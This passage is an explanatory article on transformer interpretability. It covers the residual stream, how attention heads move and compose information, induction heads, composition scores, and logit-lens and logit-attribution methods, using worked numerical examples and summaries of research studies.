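# The residual stream and attention heads in transformers: how information moves, and how it is used to locate and edit behaviour

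## What the residual stream is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, call the vector at a position, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream.

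The term "residual stream" in this sense comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, which the AI company Anthropic published in December 2021. The underlying design is older. Highway networks and LSTMs, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, already carried a signal forward and added to it, and residual networks made the practice standard in image recognition. Elhage and colleagues claimed little novelty for the separate pieces. They rewrote the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that makes the addition visible. This form holds for standard transformers of any size, but their findings about particular components came from toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

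### From text to logits

If each word is one token, the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" has five positions. A decoder-only transformer, the type that generates text from left to right, looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. This row, the embedding, is the first state of the stream at that position. Older models also add a vector that encodes the position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most recent models instead introduce positional information inside the attention step, so the stream starts as the token's embedding alone.

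The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has attention heads followed by an MLP. A head working at the fifth position transforms the vectors at positions one to five and adds a weighted sum of the results to the fifth vector. This is the only step that moves information from one position to another. In the example, a head might copy the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model has to predict a verb. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result to that vector. The next layer repeats both steps with different weights.

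After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with each vector in the unembedding matrix, which holds one for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the scores at "cabinet" matter for continuing the sentence.

Since every step adds, the stream at position i after any number of layers is a plain sum:

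xᵢ = eᵢ + Σ (head writes at i so far) + Σ (MLP writes at i so far)

Here eᵢ is the embedding, and a "write" is whatever vector a component adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, reach the same formula by unrolling the layer-by-layer update. "Reading" is shorthand as well. It means that a component multiplies the stream by a matrix of its own, R, before doing anything else, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum:

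R xᵢ = R eᵢ + Σ R (head writes) + Σ R (MLP writes)

So a component in layer 30 receives a term from the embedding and a term from every write in layers 1 to 29 at that position, without the layers in between having to pass anything along. If an earlier component produced its write by multiplying an internal vector c by an output matrix W, a later component that reads through a matrix R receives RWc. Elhage and colleagues call RW a "virtual weight" because it acts like a direct connection between two layers, even if they are far apart. Any later component can read any earlier write, but the connection is close to zero if R barely responds to what W produces.

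### A four-number example

This example uses a stream with four entries to show the arithmetic, though real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands. The numbers are invented, and the model has one head and one MLP. Let the unembedding vector for "are" be (1, −1, 1, 0) and the one for "is" be (1, 1, 0, 0). A logit is the dot product of the stream with one of these vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

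| At the position of "cabinet" | Vector | Part of the logit for "are" | Part of the logit for "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Head's write | (0, −2, 1, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| MLP's write | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | (2, −1, 2, 1) | 5 | 1 |

With logits of 5 and 1, and no other candidates, the model gives "are" a probability of 98%. The embedding alone would have given "is" 88%, because "cabinet" is singular and the embedding contains no information about the words before it. Elhage and colleagues treat that first row as a transformer with no layers, which can only learn which token tends to follow which. Every larger model contains the same direct path from embedding to unembedding, which helps it predict "Obama" after "Barack".

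The table also splits each logit into one part per write, a procedure called logit attribution. This works because the dot product, like the matrix R, distributes over the sum.

A direction is a vector of length one in the stream's space. Subtracting the vector for "is" from the vector for "are" gives (0, −2, 1, 0), and dividing that by its length, √5, gives a direction that separates the plural verb from the singular. The dot product of the stream with this direction measures how much of the direction the stream contains. The embedding contributes −0.89, the head 2.24 and the MLP 0.45, for a total of 1.79. When researchers say that a model represents a property "as a direction", they mean that a dot product of this kind tracks the property across many texts. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They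 add that finding one direction for a concept does not show that it is the model's only representation of that concept.

### What follows from addition

The individual entries of the stream need not mean anything. If we rotate the first two axes of the example by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), the stream changes from (2, −1, 2, 1) to (1, 2, 2, 1). "Are" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), "is" becomes (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the logits are still 5 and 1. We could rotate a whole model this way without changing its behaviour, as long as we rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. The hidden layer inside an MLP does have one, because a nonlinear function acts on each of its entries separately. The argument about the stream rests only on the architecture, so training might still favour particular axes.

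A write also stays in the stream until something cancels it, so no layer has to refresh it. To remove the head's contribution, a later component would have to write (0, 2, −1, 0). Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mostly to the current token and write back roughly its negative. They called this role "memory management", and noted that these components might delete information only under certain conditions.

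The residual stream can carry different pieces of information at once because each head reads from and writes to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. If two heads write to subspaces that don't overlap, neither changes what the other wrote, and a later component can read one head's output without the other's.

The stream has limited room, though. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. All communication between these two groups of neurons has to pass through the stream. The embeddings and unembeddings in their models mostly occupied a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves some room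 for other information.

Models are usually thought to store more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Two random directions in it typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016, in magnitude, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. If a hundred others are present at equal strength, with random signs, the interference is about 0.16, which is tolerable. With thousands, it becomes comparable to the signal, so superposition works only when few features are active at once.

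This remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. In its favour, single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and methods that decompose the stream into a larger set of directions have recovered millions of features. But the same methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

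### What the sum leaves out: normalisation

Published versions of the additive equation usually omit layer normalisation. In most current designs, each component, like the unembedding, rescales its own copy of the stream to a standard size before using it. This leaves the stream itself unchanged, so the sum remains exact. (An older arrangement, Post-Norm, normalises after each addition and so rescales the stream itself.) Elhage and colleagues show that almost all of layer normalisation can be folded into neighbouring weight matrices, including subtracting the mean, which is a fixed linear step. The division cannot be folded in, because the divisor depends on the whole vector.

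That number matters, although equations usually omit it. A common variant divides by the root mean square of the entries. In the example this is 1.58, so the gap between the two logits shrinks from 4 to 2.5, and "are" still has the higher logit. If another component then writes (0, 0, 0, 9), the raw logits do not change, because neither verb's vector has anything in the fourth place. But the root mean square rises to 5.2 and the gap falls to 0.77, so the model becomes much less certain about the verb. For a fixed input the scaling is only a common factor, so researchers can often ignore it. But the factor differs between inputs and between components at different depths, so comparing raw contributions across them can mislead.

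### Several streams in place of one

Some recent models depart further from this picture. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps n parallel streams at each position, each starting as a copy of the embedding. Each attention or MLP block takes a learned weighted sum of the streams as its input and writes its output back to all of them with learned weights. A learned n × n matrix also mixes the streams at each block, and the model adds them together before the unembedding. In one-billion-parameter models, four streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781, while a single stream with learned weights did no better than the ordinary design.

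At larger scale, the mixing amplified signals too much, because an early write reaches a late layer multiplied by every mixing matrix in between, and nothing keeps that product near one. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries and rows and columns that each sum to one, so mixing can only average the streams. Peak amplification fell to about 1.6 times, and training with four streams took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek has since released models built this way, including V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

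The additive equation still holds in these models, but each term now has mixing weights that vary with the input. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. How much this matters depends on how a trained model uses its extra streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied small models, with 120 and 360 million parameters, and found that signal and interpretable features gathered in one dominant stream, which leaves something close to an ordinary transformer. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no such collapse in V4-Flash, where the dominant stream changed with depth and the streams held clearly different vectors. However, mixing took place mostly in the first half of the network. Switching it off in layers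 22 to 42 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 1.9%, while switching it off in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. In the later half of this model, the single-stream description therefore still fits each stream fairly well when taken separately.

### Observing a value and changing it

A researcher can record an internal value while the model runs, or overwrite it and let the model run on. Recording can show what information is present, but overwriting is needed to test whether the output depends on it. In the example, the MLP put a 1 in the fourth place of the stream. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on such vectors, could use that entry to detect reliably that the MLP had written something. Yet setting the entry to zero changes neither raw logit, because neither verb's vector uses it, so the choice between the verbs does not depend on it.

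The sum of the writes exactly describes the run that took place, but it cannot by itself predict what a changed run would produce. Subtracting the head's write from the table leaves logits of 2 for "are" and 3 for "is". However, the MLP ran after the head, on a vector that already contained the head's write. If the MLP wrote only because that vector contained a plural signal, then removing the head and running the model again removes both writes, and the logits are 1 for "are" and 3 for "is".

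Zhao and colleagues found that V4-Flash relies on more of its four streams than is suggested by the weights with which each block reads from and writes to them. These weights were concentrated on about two streams. The researchers then kept only the largest weights for each token and scaled them up to preserve the total. Keeping three streams raised perplexity by at most 2.7%. Keeping two raised it by 12 to 14% and lowered the average score on six benchmarks by 2.9 to 6.6 percentage points.

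## How an attention head moves information between positions

The table in the four-number example listed the head's write at the position of "cabinet" as (0, −2, 1, 0), without showing how it was computed. An actual head computes its write from the stream vectors at the current position and earlier positions, using four weight matrices. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head reads from, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them.

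### From queries and keys to a write

At every position j, the head multiplies the stream vector xⱼ by three of its matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query qⱼ = W_Q xⱼ, a key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, the stream vector has 768 entries and each of the shorter vectors has 64.

The head scores position j for position i by taking the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and dividing it by the square root of the head's width (√64 = 8 in GPT-2 small). A softmax over position i and all earlier positions turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The weight Aᵢⱼ is how much position i draws on position j, and the grid of these weights is the attention pattern A. Later positions get a weight of zero because the model has to predict them.

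The head then averages the values using these weights, and W_O turns the result back into a vector of the stream's size:

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

h(x)ᵢ = W_O rᵢ

Each weight Aᵢⱼ is a single number, so W_O can move inside the sum:

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues write this for all positions at once as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

The tensor product ⊗ means here that A mixes vectors across positions, while W_O W_V transforms each vector separately. The formula comes from writing the three steps as (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) x, where Id is the identity matrix and leaves its side unchanged. Multiplying the left-hand factors gives A, and multiplying the right-hand factors gives W_O W_V.

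Queries and keys combine in the same way, because the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ equals xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. The head's behaviour therefore depends only on two matrix products. The first, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, is the core of the QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern. The second, W_OV = W_O W_V, is the core of the OV circuit, which sets what information the head copies and how it writes it. In GPT-2 small both are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64, which confines the head to a small subspace.

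### An example with two positions

Suppose the text contains only "keys" and "cabinet", and the head has width one, so queries, keys and values are single numbers. Let W_Q read the first entry of the stream, let W_K read the fourth, and let W_V read the second and reverse its sign. Let W_O be the column (0, −2, 1, 0). At "cabinet" the stream is (2, 1, 0, 0), as before, so the query there is 2.

| | "keys" | "cabinet" |
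|---|---|---|
| Stream vector x | (1, −1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Key | 1 | 0 |
| Score against the query at "cabinet" | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Value | 1 | −1 |
| W_OV x | (0, −2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, −1, 0) |
| Weight × W_OV x | (0, −1.76, 0.88, 0) | (0, 0.24, −0.12, 0) |

The head adds the two vectors in the last row and writes (0, −1.52, 0.76, 0) at "cabinet". That raises the logit for "are" from 1 to 3.28 and lowers the logit for "is" from 3 to 1.48.

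If we reverse the sign of W_Q, the two attention weights swap places and the write becomes (0, 1.52, −0.76, 0), but the row for W_OV x doesn't change. If we reverse the sign of W_V instead, the write changes sign and the attention weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12. Where a head reads and what it copies are therefore separable in the weight matrices, but on real text the two still tend to vary together because both circuits read the same stream vectors.

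Separability also limits what one head can do. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out each circuit with the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table of token pairs. The QK table gives the attention score between any two tokens, and the OV table gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of any other. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. Together they describe "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current one jointly raise the probability of a next token. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK table pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV table pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither can represent all three words at once. The researchers often found such errors in their models' weights.

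### Attention weight and the amount moved

A head can give a position a large attention weight and still move little information from it, because the head multiplies each weight by a value, which may be close to zero. Suppose that "keys" in the example had a value of 0.05 instead of 1. Its weight would still be 0.88, but its contribution would shrink to 0.044 times (0, −2, 1, 0). The contribution from "cabinet", with a weight of only 0.12, would be almost three times as large.

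Elhage and colleagues found that trained heads similarly sometimes use certain tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, as a resting position when nothing else matches. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend somewhere, and a small value vector at the resting position keeps it from writing much. They therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at its source, a measure that Kobayashi and colleagues had also introduced. The product measures how large a vector the head took from each position. Finding out whether anything later in the model used that vector requires an intervention, such as blocking the head from reading the position.

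An attention pattern can also mislead because it shows only which position a head read from, and by the middle layers the vector at that position also contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head that attends to "cabinet" may be copying the plural signal that came from "keys".

### Holding the attention pattern fixed

In an attention-only model, apart from layer normalisation, the softmax that produces the attention pattern is the only nonlinear step. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model on a text, recording every head's attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Every remaining step in the second run is a matrix multiplication or an addition, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

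For a model with two layers, multiplying everything out gives a sum of paths from tokens to logits:

logits = [Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ Aʰ ⊗ W_U W_OVʰ W_E + Σ Aʰ² Aʰ¹ ⊗ W_U W_OVʰ² W_OVʰ¹ W_E] t

Here t is the tokens, W_E the embedding and W_U the unembedding. The first term is the direct path, which involves no heads. The next sum has one term for every head h in either layer, and the last has one for every pair of a first-layer head h1 and a second-layer head h2. If the attention patterns are held fixed, adding v to the stream at position j changes one head's output at position i by exactly Aᵢⱼ W_OV v. A steering vector passes through an OV circuit in the same way.

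Like the sum of writes, the linear version is exact for the run that produced it but can give wrong predictions for a run that has been changed. In the two-position example, if the attention pattern is fixed, halving the vector at "keys" halves its contribution from 0.88 to 0.44 times (0, −2, 1, 0). In an ordinary run, halving the vector also halves its key, so the attention weight falls from 0.88 to 0.73 and the contribution falls to 0.37 times the same vector. Fixing the attention patterns is not enough to make a standard transformer linear, because the divisor in layer normalisation must also be fixed and the MLPs are still nonlinear.

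### How heads build on one another

A head in a later layer computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can affect any of them. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it copies.

The attention score shows how this works. Split the stream at each position into the earlier head's write w and everything else, y, so that xᵢ = yᵢ + wᵢ. The score between positions i and j, leaving out the constant divisor, then has four parts:

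xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ = yᵢᵀ W_QK yⱼ + yᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK yⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ

The part yᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ is K-composition, because the earlier head's write enters at position j, which supplies the key. The part wᵢᵀ W_QK yⱼ is Q-composition. In the last part, the earlier head affects both the query and the key.

In V-composition, the later head copies information that the earlier head has already copied, without any change to the later head's attention pattern. The pair acts like one additional head, with the pattern Aʰ² Aʰ¹ and the matrix W_OVʰ² W_OVʰ¹. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair fetches information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs virtual attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, removing all the virtual heads' contributions while keeping the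 attention patterns fixed made little difference to the loss. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, cut each route separately in a very small model with two layers, one head per layer and a stream of eight dimensions. The model sees two names, then one of them again, and has to produce the name that appeared only once. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points, compared with 93 for the values and 27 for the keys. An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, so the subtraction must have made the second head favour the wrong name as well as removing information. The task does not require composition, since a single layer with two heads solved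 it perfectly.

### Induction heads

The best-understood use of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. In "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada", where each word and the full stop are one token each, the model has to predict what follows the second "Ada", at position 7. The model may have learned the name Ada Lovelace in training, but an induction head would also work for an invented name.

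First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into a separate subspace of the current position's residual stream. At position 2, the stream then contains "Lovelace" from the embedding and a record in the other subspace that the preceding token was "Ada".

In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 7 from the current token, "Ada". Its keys read the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at position 2 therefore encodes "Ada", matches the query and receives most of the attention. Position 1 contains the token "Ada" itself but gets no such match, because the keys respond to the preceding token. This is K-composition, and in the notation above the part of the score that matters is

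e₇ᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous token) e₁

where e₇ and e₁ are the embeddings of the two occurrences of "Ada". The score is high if the product of the two matrices responds most strongly when the two tokens are the same.

The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, "Lovelace", to position 7 and raises its logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start marker and writes very little.

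Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token. They also checked the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that it maps combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues in both circuits. This is strong evidence of copying but not proof, because some matrices have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of certain tokens they read.

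The mechanism needs at least two layers, because the previous-token head has to write before the induction head reads. In the linear version of the model, which holds attention patterns fixed, the prediction appears as a direct copy from "Lovelace" to the last position. The sum omits the previous-token head's contribution, because that head affects the prediction only through the induction head's attention pattern.

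Induction heads are often more complicated than this minimal version. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only composition in their two-layer model ran from one previous-token head to the induction heads. After correcting a bug in their code, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which could help them match a longer stretch of text.

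### Measuring connections in the weights

The diagram used a composition score, which estimates from the weights alone how well a later component can read what an earlier one writes:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

RW is the virtual weight between the two components, and the norm ‖M‖ of a matrix M is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. W is the earlier head's W_OV. R is the later head's W_QK for K-composition, the transpose of that W_QK for Q-composition, and the later head's W_OV for V-composition.

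Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the score to MLP neurons and to the embedding and unembedding, and works out its chance level. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into components, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength. Let pₖ be the share of R's total squared strength that belongs to its k-th input direction, qₗ the corresponding share for W's l-th output direction, and θₖₗ the angle between the two. Then

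C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ

So C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, and it is high if the strongest directions on both sides line up. The squared entries of a unit vector in d dimensions sum to one, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction. The weights pₖ qₗ also sum to one. If we rotate one of the matrices at random, the average is therefore

E[C²] = 1/d

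whatever the strengths are. For GPT-2 small this corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

The score measures selective alignment, not how much information could pass. If R and W are both the identity matrix, all the information passes, yet C² is 1/d.

### Narrow channels between heads

Composition scores for whole heads can miss a connection that uses only one or two directions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had shown to interact. The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A mover head copies a name from the context to the output, and inhibition heads reduce the mover head's attention to the name that occurs twice. The whole-head composition scores of these interacting pairs were not reliably higher than those of random pairs.

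They then split each head's matrix into its 64 components and scored each one. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a score for the mover head five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also had a dominant component, and a head that detects repeated tokens reached the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the best-scoring component of one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14%, although the effect was small for head 7.3. In another test, replacing an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of that component's output direction made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence, depending on the multiple's sign and size. This happened whichever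 names were used, so the channel carries a name's position in the list rather than the name itself. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

The change in attention only partly carried over to the output. Swapping the values in these channels between sentences with the names in different orders removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' logits, but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

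The same channels help explain why the model does badly with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave it a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. They varied three of the inhibition components together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the mover head to different items. With about nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the components to values in the correct item's region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, and brought it to about 51% for eight. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the result shows what the later heads can do with a good signal but doesn't provide a way for the model to solve the task unaided.

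They found no comparable narrow channel from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head. That makes sense if the size of a channel depends on how much information it carries. One dimension is enough to distinguish the first name from the second, but matching any of 50,000 tokens should take many more. Their method also has trouble with rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use. These rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so no single W_QK describes a head at every distance.

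### A map of all possible connections

Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose roles they knew. Wang, in a single-author preprint from August 2026, instead scored every possible connection between heads in seven open models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70 to 89% of head pairs in each model scored at least two standard deviations from chance, compared with only 4 to 5% in untrained models.

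Many of these pairs were below chance, which means the later head reads from directions the earlier one mostly doesn't write to. In GPT-2 small, 34% of pairs were below chance for K-composition and 65% for V-composition. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, most head pairs were above chance for Q- and K-composition after a thousand steps, and below-chance pairs became common only later.

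A score far from chance shows that information could pass between two heads easily, or hardly at all. As Wang acknowledges, it does not show that any information passes between them on a given text. For the Pythia models, Wang's formula also leaves out the rotary step, because it multiplies the query and key weights directly. And since training changes nearly all pairs, a score far from chance does not identify the important ones. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small.

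A standard clustering algorithm grouped the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that behaved most like induction heads. To measure how much this community mattered, Wang used prompts of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The drop in prediction loss from the first copy to the second measures how much the model gains from copying. Ablating a head here means replacing its output with its average, so that the output no longer depends on the text.

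| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other non-induction heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| All non-induction heads in the community | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Random sets of 30 heads, spread over the layers in the same way, removed a median of 1.9%. Head 4.11 has the strongest K-composition score with each of the five induction heads, yet ablating it alone also removed only 1.9%. Ablating it together with the other 24 heads removed 72.9%, much more than the sum of the two separate effects. These heads can probably replace one another, so testing them one at a time makes each look dispensable.

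The result was clear in GPT-2 medium, where a community of 47 heads accounted for 93.4% of the gain and random sets for 2%. The comparison with random sets was weaker in other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so a random set with the same number of heads in each layer had to include half of the community. Such a set removed 90.5% of the gain, while random sets drawn from outside the community removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random heads did so much damage that Wang does not count the model as evidence.

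Wang also searched the stream for directions that many heads share. Wang took the ten directions with the most total coupling to the heads, the embedding and the unembedding, and kept the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. For the Pythia models, finding these two requires running the model as well as reading its weights. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace at every layer removed 82 to 96% of the copying gain in six models, while deleting random pairs of directions removed at most 3%.

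This damage was more specific to copying in GPT-2 small than in the three Pythia models. In GPT-2 small, Wang's deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which makes perplexity about five times as high. This is serious, but deleting the two directions in which the stream varies most raised the loss by 7 nats and removed slightly less copying. In the Pythia models, Wang's deletion raised the loss by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so these models had lost nearly all ability to predict text. Their failure to copy is therefore weak evidence that the two deleted directions serve induction in particular.

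## Reading what the stream contains at each layer

Wang's map comes from a model's weights, so it is the same for every text. To see what the stream contains while a model processes a particular sentence, researchers have to interpret the vectors themselves. Every model already includes one tool for this, the unembedding.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. If h is the stream at that layer and F is the sum of everything that later layers add, the two calculations are

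model: logits = W_U norm(h + F)

logit lens: logits = W_U norm(h)

In the four-number example, the lens gives "is" before the head's write and "are" after it.

nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. In GPT-2, the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction from one layer to the next. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method much less reliable in other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured certain tokens whatever the text was about. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In most layers, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.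 The average final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The lens is biased partly because it sets F to zero, although later writes may not average to zero. Suppose the later layers in the four-number example added (0, −2, 0, 0) on nearly every text, raising the logit for "are" by 4 relative to "is". The lens would leave this out and so overrate "is" on those texts.

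The other reason is that a feature may lie along different directions at different depths. The unembedding fits the directions used at the end of the network, and training does not force early layers to use the same ones. In Pythia-12B, the directions in which stream vectors varied were less similar between layers that were further apart.

### A learned map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

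tuned lens: logits = W_U norm(Ah + b)

The vector b approximates what later layers add on average, and A converts the layer's directions into those the unembedding uses. Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to reproduce the model's final probabilities, without changing the model. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct next token, training does not reward the lens for predicting text better than the model does.

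In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and had lower perplexity. Its learned maps also carried over from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of additional divergence from Vicuna's output. Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's residual stream the directions that most affected the lens. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, so the lens was not relying only on incidental correlations.

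However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it can hide intermediate steps. If the model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the lens may have learned to output "Paris" from a vector in which the model has so far represented only France.

### Dividing a logit among components

Both lenses read the whole stream at once. Direct logit attribution instead splits the final scores by component, as in the four-number example, but takes normalisation into account. Let x be the final stream vector, w_c the write of component c (counting the embedding as one), and u_a and u_b the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens, with the fixed parts of normalisation folded in. Let s be the number by which normalisation divides x. The difference between the two logits is

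ℓ_a − ℓ_b = (u_a − u_b) · x / s

Since x is the sum of the writes, this equals

ℓ_a − ℓ_b = Σ_c (u_a − u_b) · w_c / s

Each term is one component's direct contribution, and every term must use the value of s from the same run.

Suppose a model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", and three components produce the whole final vector. As before, the numbers are invented. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 1, 0, 0) for "Italy", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "Spain" and (1, 0, 1, 0) for "Rome".

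| Component | Write | "Italy" | "Spain" | "Rome" | "Italy" minus "Spain" | "Italy" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (4, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Head B | (0, 3, −1, 0) | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| MLP | (0, 1, −1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | (4, 4, 0, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum divided by s = 3 | | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Head A alone would answer "Rome", and the other two components cannot separate "Italy" from "Spain". Only the sum favours "Italy".

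The attribution also depends on which wrong answer we compare with the right one. When the wrong answer is "Spain", all the credit goes to head A. When it is "Rome", head A counts against the right answer, and the credit goes to head B and the MLP.

Removing a component can also change the divisor s. The MLP contributes nothing directly to the gap between "Italy" and "Spain", but removing its write lowers s from 3 to 2.55, which widens the gap from 1.33 to 1.57.

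### Partial evidence for one answer

The example follows a pattern that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found mainly in Pythia-2.8B, in *Summing Up The Facts*. They gave the model short factual prompts, each with a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (is in the country of), and kept the prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions for the next token.

They also split each head's contribution by the position it came from. A head's write at position i is a weighted sum over source positions j, so its direct contribution is

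Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (u_a − u_b) · W_OV xⱼ / s

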